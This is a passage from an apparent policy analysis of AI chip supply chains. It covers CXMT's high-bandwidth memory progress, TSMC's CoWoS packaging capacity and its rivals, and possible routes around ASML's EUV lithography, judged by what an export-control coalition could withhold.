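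| Micron | Japan, Taiwan, later the United States | Taiwan | Taiwan, or the United States as Micron's home state |

The smallest coalition able to deny HBM4E to outsiders would be South Korea with either Taiwan or the United States. Taiwan's position is weaker than that of the United States because a memory maker cut off from TSMC could go back to a slower base die and still sell a usable product.

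Nvidia is developing its own base dies. It says they will give 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E and free some space on the processor. They could also make diverted memory less useful, because a stack built for an Nvidia processor probably won't work with a Huawei one. That would help a coalition only with stacks made for Nvidia, since Samsung and SK Hynix could still make standard ones for other buyers.

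### CXMT's progress

CXMT started with HBM2, a generation the leading firms had long since moved beyond. Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* reported that CXMT had begun production before its 2026 target. By October 2025 it had sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, according to DIGITIMES, and planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026.

That launch slipped. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had not placed any orders for mass production. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to make 8-die stacks reliably and might skip HBM3, partly because its customers wanted something more competitive for 2027.

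On 31 August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. Notebookcheck's *China's CXMT makes important brakthrough to produce HBM3E memory chips* suggested that high-volume production might follow within weeks, but that did not happen. In late October, Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited a source who expected only limited production to begin within the next two months. Two sources put CXMT's yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Alibaba's chip unit and Cambricon are testing the memory, and CXMT plans to expand production in 2027, according to The Investor.

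In an earlier model of 8-die HBM3, Wang and colleagues assumed that 35% of the memory dies work and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, which gives an overall yield of about 25%. A 70% survival rate over eight bonds means that each bond succeeds 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of 12-die stacks would survive, and the overall yield would be about 20%, the bottom of Reuters' range, though Reuters does not give the number of layers. On these figures, CXMT loses more memory to faulty dies than to bad stacking, so better bonding machines alone would not bring it close to SK Hynix.

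Estimates of CXMT's lag vary with the measure used. In October 2025, DIGITIMES cited analysts who put it at three to four years. SK Hynix began mass production of HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT will be a little under three years behind if it starts by the end of 2026. But one of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, which dates from 2022. By that measure the lag is more than four years. Meanwhile, Samsung began shipping HBM4 in February 2026 and sent out HBM4E samples in May.

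### How far CXMT can get without EUV

Zakaria, a semiconductor researcher, looked at each manufacturing step to see where export controls would stop CXMT. He does not expect the vertical connections to be a serious obstacle. Leading firms make the holes for these connections 3 to 5 microns wide, and the Chinese toolmaker AMEC advertises a machine that can etch holes as narrow as 1 micron. When he wrote in November 2025, export controls did not cover the bonding machines for HBM. CXMT's difficulties with stacking therefore come mostly from inexperience, which it can overcome by making more stacks.

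The memory dies are a bigger problem. In 2025 CXMT was three process generations behind the leaders, though its process was good enough for HBM3. Micron made the next two generations with DUV machines and used EUV for one layer of the generation after that. Zakaria concludes that CXMT could reach HBM4 the same way, but that HBM4E would be very difficult without EUV. The base die becomes an obstacle at about the same point, because SMIC can't match TSMC's logic processes. CXMT could still make a slower HBM4 with a DRAM-process base die or a 12 nm logic one.

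Huawei's plans are consistent with this. Its Ascend 970, due in late 2028, needs 14.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and Epoch AI infers that Huawei expects Chinese memory to be between HBM3E and HBM4 by then. Wang and colleagues add that Huawei and CXMT can design memory outside the industry standards, which could close much of the bandwidth gap. If that works, comparing memory by generation will understate the performance of Chinese memory.

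### When Chinese HBM would be enough

CXMT can expand quickly. According to Notebookcheck, it builds cleanrooms in about 12 months, half the usual time. But its share of the world's HBM wafers overstates its share of usable memory, because its yield is about 25%, compared with 70% for other manufacturers. At those yields, with 12% of the wafers in 2028, CXMT would make roughly 5% of the world's usable HBM. If it doubled its yield, it would make about 9%. Both figures are slightly too high because they ignore that CXMT's wafers hold fewer bits.

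A coalition can no longer deny outsiders all HBM by controlling South Korean memory. But that memory will still matter in 2028 to a coalition that wants to keep outsiders well behind the leading developers, because CXMT's output will still be too small. By about 2030, China may have enough HBM for several very large training runs a year, if it adds wafers as fast as forecasters expect and its yields improve. Memory controls would then still limit how many accelerators China could make, but would no longer prevent it from making a dangerous number.

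South Korea would still matter after that, because its memory would be better and much more plentiful than China's. China probably won't be able to make HBM4E or later generations until it has EUV machines in volume, which is unlikely before 2033. If South Korea sold freely in 2031, it would give Chinese accelerators a large boost, even though China could by then make many accelerators without South Korean memory.

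## Is advanced packaging a lasting chokepoint or a passing shortage?

Advanced packaging is mostly a passing shortage. TSMC does close to 90% of this work for AI accelerators, but it owes that position more to experience and early investment than to tools nobody else can buy. Its capacity has grown about ninefold in three years but still falls short of demand. Intel, Samsung and Amkor can do similar work on a smaller scale, and Chinese companies almost certainly package Huawei's accelerators already. By 2028, four states, including China, could probably package accelerators in volume.

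### How CoWoS works

A lithography machine exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, so a single die can't be larger than about 858 mm². Nvidia came close to that limit years ago. The processor in its H100 covers 814 mm², with six memory stacks around it, according to SemiAnalysis. To add more computing power, designers now put several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two dies of nearly the maximum size with eight stacks of HBM.

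Those parts need a great many connections. Each stack of HBM3E has 1,024 data lines, so eight stacks need more than 8,000, and the two processor dies need thousands more between them. The laminated boards under ordinary chips have wiring that is much too coarse. CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", adds a finely wired layer called an interposer between the dies and the board:

1. A fab prints copper wiring on a silicon wafer and fills vertical holes with metal, which turns the wafer into a sheet of interposers.
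2. Machines place the logic dies and memory stacks on the interposers and join them with tiny solder bumps.
3. The packager fills the gaps with resin and grinds down the back of the wafer until the vertical connections show.
4. It cuts the wafer into units, mounts each one on a board (the substrate) and tests it.

For its largest packages, TSMC replaces most of the interposer with small silicon bridges set in resin, because a very large sheet of silicon cracks and warps easily.

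TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028, according to Epoch AI. Large square packages fit badly on a round wafer. A 300 mm wafer has room for about ten packages of the 2026 size, but only two or three of the 2028 size. The number of accelerators TSMC can package will therefore grow more slowly than the number of wafers it processes, although each accelerator will be more powerful. To control costs, TSMC is also developing CoPoS, a process that uses rectangular panels, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's account of the company's October 2026 investor call.

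### Capacity and customers

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below come from analysts and equipment suppliers.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | about 130,000 |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 (target) |
| 2028 | 260,000 (plan) |

Epoch AI compiled the first three rows. The 2026 and 2027 figures come from Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), and the 2028 plan comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). Earlier forecasts were too low. In 2023, Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity* reported a plan for about 20,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024, but TSMC reached nearly twice that. It also passed its original 2026 target of 110,000.

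Nvidia is the largest customer by far. It reserved 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's output, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, with Broadcom and AMD next. The bank Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia's share to fall in 2027 as AMD's rises, as Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* puts numbers on the shift:

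| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share | 53% | 46% |
| AMD's share | 9% | 20% |
| Total demand, wafers | 1.4 million | 2.7 million |

About half of AMD's 2027 wafers would go into Venice, a server processor that is not an AI accelerator. Venice would take a tenth of all CoWoS demand. A control on packaging would still mainly affect AI, but less exclusively than it would have in 2025.

If capacity grows steadily through each year, TSMC can process about 1.2 million wafers in 2026 and 2.0 to 2.3 million in 2027. Both totals are below the demand estimates, so the shortage will probably last through 2027 unless other companies take some of the work. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said packaging was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". Packaging capacity was still short in the third quarter, according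 to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026).

### What money can fix

Packaging would be a chokepoint if a newcomer with plenty of money couldn't enter within a few years because it couldn't buy the tools or skills it needed. Packaging has some features of both a chokepoint and a shortage, but it is mostly a shortage.

Packaging lines are quicker to build than wafer fabs. Suppliers need at least seven to nine months to deliver the equipment, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). A wafer fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output, Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Packaging is also cheaper. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, and only 10–20% of that will go to packaging, testing, mask-making and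 other items combined.

An interposer's wires are far wider than those in a modern processor, so a fab can print them without EUV, using machines from the early 2000s. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and the large cloud companies are turning to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry that stopped competing at the leading edge in 2018.

The skill is harder to acquire. TSMC's CoWoS yield is above 98%, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026). A failed package wastes the finished logic and memory inside it, so a newcomer with a yield of 85% would lose 15% of its HBM at this step alone. A rich customer might tolerate that loss for a year or two while the newcomer improved, but it would do more harm to a country short of HBM.

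Price is a minor obstacle. A CoWoS wafer costs nearly $10,000, according to Live in the Future, which cites TrendForce. At ten packages per wafer, that is about $1,000 per accelerator, which might sell for $40,000. The increase described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* would add about $200 per accelerator, or 0.5% of the selling price. Buyers could easily pay several times TSMC's price to a new packager that delivered working chips.

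Some of the materials may be harder to replace than the packaging itself. The substrate needs an insulating film that comes almost entirely from Ajinomoto and a low-expansion fabric called T-glass that comes mostly from Nitto Boseki, both Japanese companies. Nvidia secured T-glass and substrates early, while Google ran into delays over missing components, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. Other producers are trying to make both materials, so Japan's position may weaken, but for now a coalition has another reason to include Japan.

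### The alternatives to TSMC

A customer usually designs a chip for one packager's method and then tests samples for months before ordering in volume. It cannot easily move an existing accelerator to another company when TSMC runs out of packaging capacity, so other packagers matter mostly for chips still in design.

| Company | Main sites for this work | Use in accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan | Leading chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon |
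| ASE | Taiwan | Later steps of CoWoS, on chips that TSMC has started |
| Amkor | South Korea; Arizona from 2028 | Later steps of CoWoS; preparing to do more |
| Intel | New Mexico; expanding in Malaysia | Its own chips with HBM; outside customers still testing or preparing |
| Samsung | South Korea | Accelerators from smaller designers |

Intel has the most credible alternative. Its EMIB method embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate where two dies meet, so it needs no interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, runs vertical connections through the bridges to supply power to the latest memory. Intel has already used EMIB to attach HBM to its own processors, including those in Aurora, an American government supercomputer. Google reportedly plans to use EMIB for an upcoming TPU, and Live in the Future lists Amazon, SK Hynix and MediaTek among other companies testing it.

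Wei told investors in July that EMIB-T "looks good" and that TSMC would welcome it. His welcome is believable because TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and sells more of them if another company can package the dies. But he also said in October that TSMC was already mass-producing packages about five times the maximum die size and that he thought no other company could. Wei has an interest in saying so, though no rival has publicly shown otherwise.

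Samsung's packaging method, I-Cube, resembles CoWoS, and the South Korean start-up Rebellions uses it for an accelerator with HBM3E. Samsung also makes logic dies and HBM, so South Korea could supply a coalition with complete accelerators without sending anything to Taiwan.

Outside assembly companies are expanding while TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity remains "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). ASE, one of these companies, works mainly in Taiwan, so much of the expansion will shorten the queue without adding another state to the supply chain or reducing anyone's dependence on Taiwan.

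### When Arizona's chips can stay in America

TSMC already makes advanced logic dies in Arizona, but those used in accelerators still go to Taiwan for packaging. The flight adds little time or cost. But a blockade of Taiwan, or a decision by its government, could leave American factories with dies that nobody nearby could package.

Amkor's plant in Peoria, Arizona, should be the first to change this. TSMC agreed in 2024 to buy packaging services there, and in October 2025 Amkor broke ground on a $7 billion campus, where it expects to begin production in early 2028. TSMC also plans two packaging plants in Arizona, according to Roadshowing, a site that summarises investor calls. In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion for wafer and packaging plants in the state, but Wei declined to give a firm schedule.

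If Amkor keeps to its plan and needs a year or so to raise output, Arizona's dependence on Taiwanese packaging should begin to ease in 2028. It probably won't end for most accelerators made in the state until 2029 or 2030, because TSMC's own packaging plants have no public opening date and its Arizona wafer output will also be growing. Intel's New Mexico site could help sooner, but only with chips designed for EMIB.

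### China's packaging industry

Packaging is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry. In conventional packaging, a company fixes a die to a board, connects it with fine wires or solder balls, and seals it in plastic. This work needs cheaper tools and more labour than making wafers, so foreign chip companies moved much of it to China and South-East Asia decades ago. China's JCET and Tongfu became two of the world's four largest contract packagers. JCET bought the Singaporean company STATS ChipPAC in 2015. Tongfu took control of AMD's plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, in 2016 and has packaged AMD processors ever since.

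Experience with ordinary packages does not automatically carry over to interposers and HBM. But JCET says it has produced multi-die packages in volume since 2023, and SJ Semiconductor, a smaller company near Shanghai, specialises in silicon interposers.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the best evidence that Chinese companies can package AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025, and Chinese companies almost certainly did the packaging. Many contained TSMC dies, but TSMC no longer supplied Huawei openly and would not have packaged them.

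Huawei needs little packaging capacity. If a wafer holds 25 Ascend packages, which is about right for the 910C, the 1.5 million chips expected in 2026 require 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month. That is 4% of TSMC's capacity and well under half of what TSMC had at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 implies 3 to 4.5 million much larger chips. At ten per wafer, those would need 25,000 to 38,000 wafers a month, roughly what TSMC had by the end of 2024. Chinese companies would have four years for an expansion that took TSMC much less time.

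Packaging quality is less certain. Huawei plans to gain speed mostly by putting more silicon in each package, which is why Epoch AI calls its near-term plans "largely a packaging roadmap". Each added die or memory stack increases the chance that a package will fail and makes the failure more expensive. Neither Huawei nor its packagers have published yields. Poor yields could delay the Ascend 970 or reduce the number produced, but are unlikely to stop Huawei from making accelerators altogether.

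### How many states could supply packaging

The number of states that can do advanced packaging depends on which packages are counted. Several can already join a processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Taiwan is the only place known to mass-produce the very largest packages.

| State | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Largest packages, high volume | Largest packages, high volume |
| United States | Leading accelerators, moderate volume | Largest packages, high volume |
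| South Korea | Leading accelerators, moderate volume | Largest packages, moderate volume |
| China | Huawei's accelerators, lower yield | Large packages, high volume |
| Malaysia | Possibly some EMIB work | Leading accelerators, moderate volume |

These judgements are based on company plans, and the rows for the United States and Malaysia could easily change depending on what Intel's customers do. Four states could probably supply packaging in useful volume by 2028, and five by 2030. Japan might become a sixth if Rapidus, its state-backed foundry, succeeds with the packaging line it is developing.

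To deny accelerators to outsiders, a coalition would therefore do better to withhold EUV machines, which come from one state, or good HBM, which comes from two or three. Withholding packaging would hardly affect China, and other outsiders could ask China to package their chips. Packaging plants would be more useful for tracking accelerators, because the operator of a plant that joins logic to HBM knows exactly how many accelerators the plant has finished. By 2030, a coalition that relied on such counts would need inspectors in at least five states, including China.

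## Could other lithography or other kinds of hardware bypass ASML?

No alternative to ASML's EUV machines is likely to reach volume production of advanced processors before 2030. Companies in Japan and the United States have printed very fine features by other methods, but they have not shown that their machines are accurate, clean and fast enough for a processor factory. China's best-documented plan, Huawei's LogicFolding, stacks layers of transistors that SMIC prints on existing, older lithography machines.

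The owner's nationality matters to a coalition as much as the technology. A working Japanese or American machine would make Japan or the United States a supplier of fine lithography alongside the Netherlands, but a coalition already needs both countries for other inputs. A working Chinese machine would give states outside the coalition their own source of fine lithography.

| Route | Would it replace an ASML scanner? | Next claimed date | Main owner |
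|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoimprint | Yes | 2027, templates for 1.4 nm-class chips | Japan |
| X-ray lithography | Yes | 2028, first customer designs | United States |
| Electron-beam writing | Yes, but very slowly | About 2029, prototype | Russia |
| Directed self-assembly | No, it refines a printed pattern | None as a replacement | Materials firms in several states |
| Free-electron laser | No, it feeds light to a scanner | 2028, prototype | United States |
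| Storage ring | No, it feeds light to a scanner | None | China |
| LogicFolding | No, it stacks dies from older scanners | 2030, first AI accelerator | China |

### Nanoimprint

Nanoimprint lithography presses a circuit pattern into liquid resin with a quartz stamp called a template. *Nanoimprint Lithography* (Koch and Patel, 2025) describes how Canon's machine does this. An inkjet head deposits droplets of resin, the machine presses the template onto one field of the wafer, and a flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resin. Each imprint takes about 1.3 seconds. No lens or mirror blurs the pattern, so the resolution depends mainly on the electron beam that wrote the master template. Canon launched the machine in 2023 for 5 nm-class chips and beyond. Tom's Hardware reports that Dai Nippon Printing plans to mass-produce 1.4 nm-class templates in 2027.

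The template wears out because it touches every wafer. Koch and Patel put its life at about 50 wafers in customers' trials, compared with well over 100,000 for an ordinary mask. Each of the machine's four cells imprints 25 wafers an hour, so a cell would use up a template in two hours. Canon can copy templates quickly, but inspecting one takes about as long as it lasts in production, and an unnoticed flaw would repeat in every field it imprints.

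*Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography*, a Canon slide deck (Resnick, 2026), lists a much longer template life of 80 lots, or 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. Kioxia's and Micron's complaints about defects and template life carry more weight, even though Canon's figure is newer, because both memory makers have tried the technology and would benefit from a cheap substitute for EUV.

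Resnick also reports that random defects stayed at or below 0.03 per square centimetre over five months. That is low enough for flash memory, which can work around bad cells. If every defect were fatal, the yield formula used earlier for SMIC implies that 89% of 400 mm² processor dies would survive one imprinted layer at that density, and only 30% would survive ten. The average alignment error, about 2.4 nm, is similar to that of ASML's best immersion machines but far above the 0.9 nm of its latest EUV machines.

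Canon seems to be hedging. In November 2026 it announced a conventional type of DUV machine, its first new dry ArF scanner in 24 years, according to 辛 (2026), in *时隔24年，佳能再次推出ArF干式半导体光刻机新产品*. It still sells nanoimprint machines, and van Gerven (2025), in *Nanoimprint lithography won't compete with EUV anytime soon*, thinks they could suit sensors, optics and less advanced chips.

A coalition would need Japan to control these machines, but Koch and Patel point out that Japan's rules do not prohibit re-export, so a buyer elsewhere could pass a machine on to a Chinese fab. SMIC or Huawei might accept the machine's faults because they have nothing better. China also has a nanoimprint company, Prinano, which announced in June 2026 that it had validated mass production of photonic chips without DUV machines. Such chips are used in optical communication, sensing and lidar (Liu 2026, *Chinese start-up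 says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*), and they are much easier to print than an AI processor.

### X-ray lithography

X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light and can in principle print finer features. IBM built chips with them in the 1990s, but conventional lithography kept improving and the industry lost interest. Substrate, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, has revived the idea, using a particle accelerator as the light source.

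Substrate's test images show lines 12 nm wide. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, call the results promising but note that the gaps between the lines are 24 nm. The pattern therefore repeats every 36 nm, while the finest layers of future processes will need patterns that repeat about every 20 to 22 nm. Substrate reports an alignment error of 1.6 nm, but Patel, Koch and colleagues would want 1.0 to 1.2 nm for the most demanding layers.

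Shorter wavelengths also make printing less even, because each photon carries more energy:

E (in electronvolts) ≈ 1,240 / λ (in nanometres)

A photon of EUV light has 92 electronvolts and one at 6.5 nm has about 190, so the same dose contains about half as many photons. The random variation in their number, relative to the average, is then about 44% larger, so more features fail to print by chance. X-rays can also pass through the resist and damage the transistors underneath. Substrate has not published its wavelength, so outsiders cannot tell how serious either problem would be for its machine.

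Substrate plans to use its machines in its own American fabs rather than sell them. Patel and colleagues' best case allows two years to develop the process, one to design chips and one to raise output, with volume production in late 2029. They say this would be far faster than the industry normally moves. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, though the people who did the technical analysis had no access to Substrate's confidential information.

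Money is another obstacle. Substrate had raised $100 million by its launch (Hutcheson 2025, *The Chip Insider®– Substrate X-Ray Lithography*), less than half the price of one EUV machine. The early 2030s therefore look more realistic than 2029. If Substrate succeeded, the United States could make advanced logic without Dutch machines, and a Dutch refusal to cooperate would harm a coalition less. But Patel and colleagues expect spies and imitators, and say that Chinese teams are already working on X-ray lithography.

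### Electron beams and self-assembling films

An electron beam can draw a circuit directly on a wafer, without a mask. Its resolution is excellent, and mask makers already depend on it, but it is extremely slow. Koch and Patel say that a modern mask takes at least eight hours to write, even on a multi-beam machine. The pattern on a full-size mask measures 104 by 132 mm. A 300 mm wafer has about five times that area, so one layer would take about 41 hours at the same rate. ASML's EUV machine could expose about 9,000 wafers in that time.

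More beams would help, but Mapper, a Dutch company that spent years building a machine with thousands of them, went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its patents. A Russian start-up is now trying what appears to be a similar approach. It has built and tested an electron source with many cathodes and hopes to have a prototype machine in about three years, according to TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world*. Its target is five minutes per wafer, or 12 wafers an hour. That is about 5% of an EUV machine's output, though a government that needed only a few thousand chips might accept it. Success would give outsiders their own way to make chips, but a prototype in 2029 would still be far from a working factory.

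Directed self-assembly uses chemistry to form part of a chip's pattern. The fab coats a wafer with molecules made of two different plastics joined end to end. When the fab heats the film, the plastics separate into regular stripes, and the length of the molecules sets the spacing. A coarser pattern underneath guides the stripes into place, so the fab still needs a scanner to print that pattern and to cut the stripes afterwards. Defects in the stripes have kept the method out of most factories. Patel and colleagues expect Intel's 14A process to use it alongside ASML's newest EUV machines. A Chinese fab could try the method with immersion machines, but it would still need those machines.

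### Light from particle accelerators

A free-electron laser could replace the tin plasma that makes light for ASML's machines. An accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and sends them through an undulator, a row of magnets with alternating poles. The electrons swing from side to side and emit light, which pushes them into tight bunches. 华尔街见闻's *马斯克，要颠覆EUV光刻机？* explains that the N electrons in a bunch then radiate in step, so their combined power grows with N² instead of N.

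The wavelength depends on the magnets and the energy of the beam:

λ = (λᵤ / 2γ²) × (1 + K² / 2)

Here λᵤ is the distance over which the magnets repeat, γ is the electron's total energy divided by its energy at rest, and K measures the strength of the magnets. For a beam of one billion electronvolts, γ is about 1,957. If the magnets repeat every 3 cm and K is 2.2, the light has a wavelength of 13.4 nm, almost exactly what an EUV scanner uses. Raising the beam energy by 41% would halve the wavelength.

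The American start-up xLight wants to put one such laser outside a fab and feed up to 20 scanners from it. In June, NIST (2026), an agency of the US Commerce Department, signed a final award of $150 million for a prototype. xLight plans to use the prototype in Albany, New York, from 2028, and has promised NIST a demonstration on existing EUV machines. When Patel and colleagues compared the two start-ups in late 2025, Substrate had exposed wafers and xLight had not. Reliability could also be a problem, because a fault in a shared laser would stop every scanner connected to it.

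xLight cannot bypass ASML, because its light is useless without a scanner. In August 2026 it was seeking a deal with the company, according to Liang (2026), in *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*. A month later ASML turned down accelerator technology backed by Elon Musk and stayed with its own 1,000-watt plasma source, as Shilov (2026), in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*, reports. For a coalition the outcome matters little. The US government could become xLight's largest shareholder, but ASML already makes its light sources in San Diego, so Washington has this kind of influence now.

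Tsinghua University in Beijing is studying a different design, called steady-state microbunching (SSMB). Electrons would circulate in a storage ring in very short bunches and emit EUV light on every lap. In 2021 Tsinghua researchers and German partners demonstrated the mechanism in a Berlin ring, though at much longer wavelengths. An EUV version would need a ring with a circumference of 100 to 150 metres. Tom's Hardware describes SSMB as still an academic project.

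SSMB would help China with only one of its two main EUV problems, the light source. A very bright source could make up for mirrors that reflect too little light, but not for mirrors that distort the image. China would still need precise optics, stages and masks. A working SSMB ring would therefore justify a somewhat earlier forecast for a Chinese EUV machine, but it would not let China do without one.

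### Huawei's LogicFolding

Huawei's LogicFolding splits a circuit across two or more bonded layers of silicon. SMIC can print each layer with the multipatterning it already uses. The layers exchange signals through directly joined copper pads, a technique called hybrid bonding. This allows many more connections than the solder bumps in a memory stack, and some signals can travel a short distance between layers instead of crossing the chip.

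Huawei's phone processor for 2026 is the first to use it. By Huawei's own measurements, the processor has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than the previous model, uses 41% less power and reaches a 13% higher peak clock speed. The density rose from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, according to TrendForce, but that figure counts the transistors in both layers and divides by the area of only one.

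LogicFolding therefore puts more transistors in each chip but doesn't get more from each wafer. SMIC still has to print every layer, so stacking doesn't relieve its wafer shortage. Huawei's target for 2031 is only to match the density of a 1.4 nm process. The transistors would still be 5 to 7 nm-class, and Epoch AI expects the chip to be worse than a true 1.4 nm chip in power efficiency, yield and cost. Fortune (2026) wrote that Huawei would defy the industry's belief that 1.4 nm chips need EUV if it could make them in quantity, but a chip that only matches the density would not be a true 1.4 nm chip.

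A phone chip is also much easier to stack than an accelerator. If a fab bonds whole wafers, it cannot discard bad dies first, so the yields of the layers multiply. The table assumes perfect bonding and the same defect density as the earlier SMIC estimates.

| Die | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 137 mm² | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | 35% | 12% | 4% |
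| Near the maximum, 800 mm² | 12% | 1–2% | 0.2% |

Huawei could avoid much of this loss by testing dies before bonding them, or by switching off faulty parts. Heat is harder to avoid. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and stacking puts one hot layer between the other and the cooler.

Huawei plans its first folded accelerator, the Ascend 990, for 2030, after several generations of phone chips. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, on a 1.6 nm-class process. LogicFolding could keep Huawei from falling further behind in the early 2030s but is unlikely to bring parity.

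### The bonding tools China can still buy

Huawei may have chosen this route partly because it can buy much of the equipment. Epoch AI compared the steps with current export controls:

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonding two wafers | EV Group (Austria) | No |
| Bonding single dies to a wafer | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials (United States) | No |
| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec (Germany), EV Group | No |
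| Inspecting the bonds | KLA and Onto (United States), Camtek (Israel) | No |
| Grinding wafers thin | DISCO and Accretech (Japan) | Slightly |
| Etching vertical connections | Lam Research (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Lam only |
| Filling vertical connections | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |

Two-layer stacks need mostly uncontrolled tools. Stacks of three or more layers, which Huawei probably needs for its 2031 target, depend more on controlled tools because signals have to pass through the middle layers.

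A coalition that wanted to stop LogicFolding would have to recruit Austria, because Austria's EV Group makes the wafer-bonding machines the technique depends on most. It would also have to act soon. Epoch AI reports that Chinese customers made up 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year, although Besi's machines have other uses. The Chinese toolmaker Naura presented its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, and the Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash chips. By the time folded accelerators appear in 2030, Chinese fabs may have enough bonding equipment to make a ban ineffective.

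### Chips that need less HBM or older factories

Other chip designs are meant to avoid the need for HBM or the newest factories. Most of them are better suited to inference (running a finished model) than to training. An inference chip can store each of a model's parameters in one byte or less. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because it also requires storing recent changes to the parameters and high-precision copies of them. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs about 1 terabyte of memory to run and 16 terabytes to train, not counting the data being processed.

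Wafer-scale chips are the most capable of these designs. The American company Cerebras makes one processor from almost a whole wafer and builds in spare cores to replace those that fail. Its third-generation chip, announced in 2024, has 44 gigabytes of fast memory on the wafer and no HBM. Holding a trillion one-byte parameters would take 23 chips. For training, Cerebras feeds in the parameters from ordinary memory outside the wafer, and customers have trained moderately large models this way.

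Cerebras avoids South Korean memory but still depends on ASML, because TSMC makes its chip on a 5 nm process that uses EUV. SMIC could in principle make a 7 nm version, and the design's spare cores would help it tolerate SMIC's low yields. However, powering and cooling a whole wafer is hard, and no Chinese company is known to sell such a system in volume. This is probably the most important design to monitor for a coalition that relies on HBM controls.

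Groq, another American company, designed an inference chip that an older factory could make. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first processor on a 14 nm process, without EUV or HBM. Each chip has only 230 megabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model would need more than 4,300 of them and a lot of wiring. But SMIC can make 14 nm chips, and Nvidia found the approach valuable enough to license Groq's technology in December 2025.

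Photonic processors calculate with light, dimming or combining beams so that their brightness represents the result of a multiplication. Their parts are far larger than transistors, so old lithography machines can print them. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter ran language and image models on a photonic processor at 65.5 trillion operations a second, about a fifteenth of an H100's peak 16-bit speed. China has research chips too, including Meteor-1. But light is hard to store, and converting signals between light and electronics takes time and energy. Photonics will probably help AI sooner by connecting accelerators than by replacing them.

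Analog in-memory computing stores each parameter as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. Voltages go in along the rows, and the current that comes out of column j is

Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + G₃ⱼV₃ + …

where V is the voltage on each row and G the conductance of each cell. The physics performs the multiplication and addition, and the parameters never have to move. In 2023 IBM researchers ran speech-recognition networks on 14 nm chips with 35 million such cells each. At one cell per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would fill nearly 29,000 of those chips. The cells are also noisy and drift over time, which inference can tolerate to some extent. Training needs many tiny, exact changes to the parameters, so analog hardware is unlikely to train frontier models this decade.

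Inference hardware could still weaken a coalition's controls on training. The Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek has chosen to run its models need HBM. If Chinese companies moved inference to chips without HBM, they could use the 950DTs for training instead. A coalition that tracked only accelerators with HBM would also miss the new chips, and many more factories can make a 14 nm chip than a 5 nm one.

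## How much leading-edge production is leaving Taiwan and South Korea?

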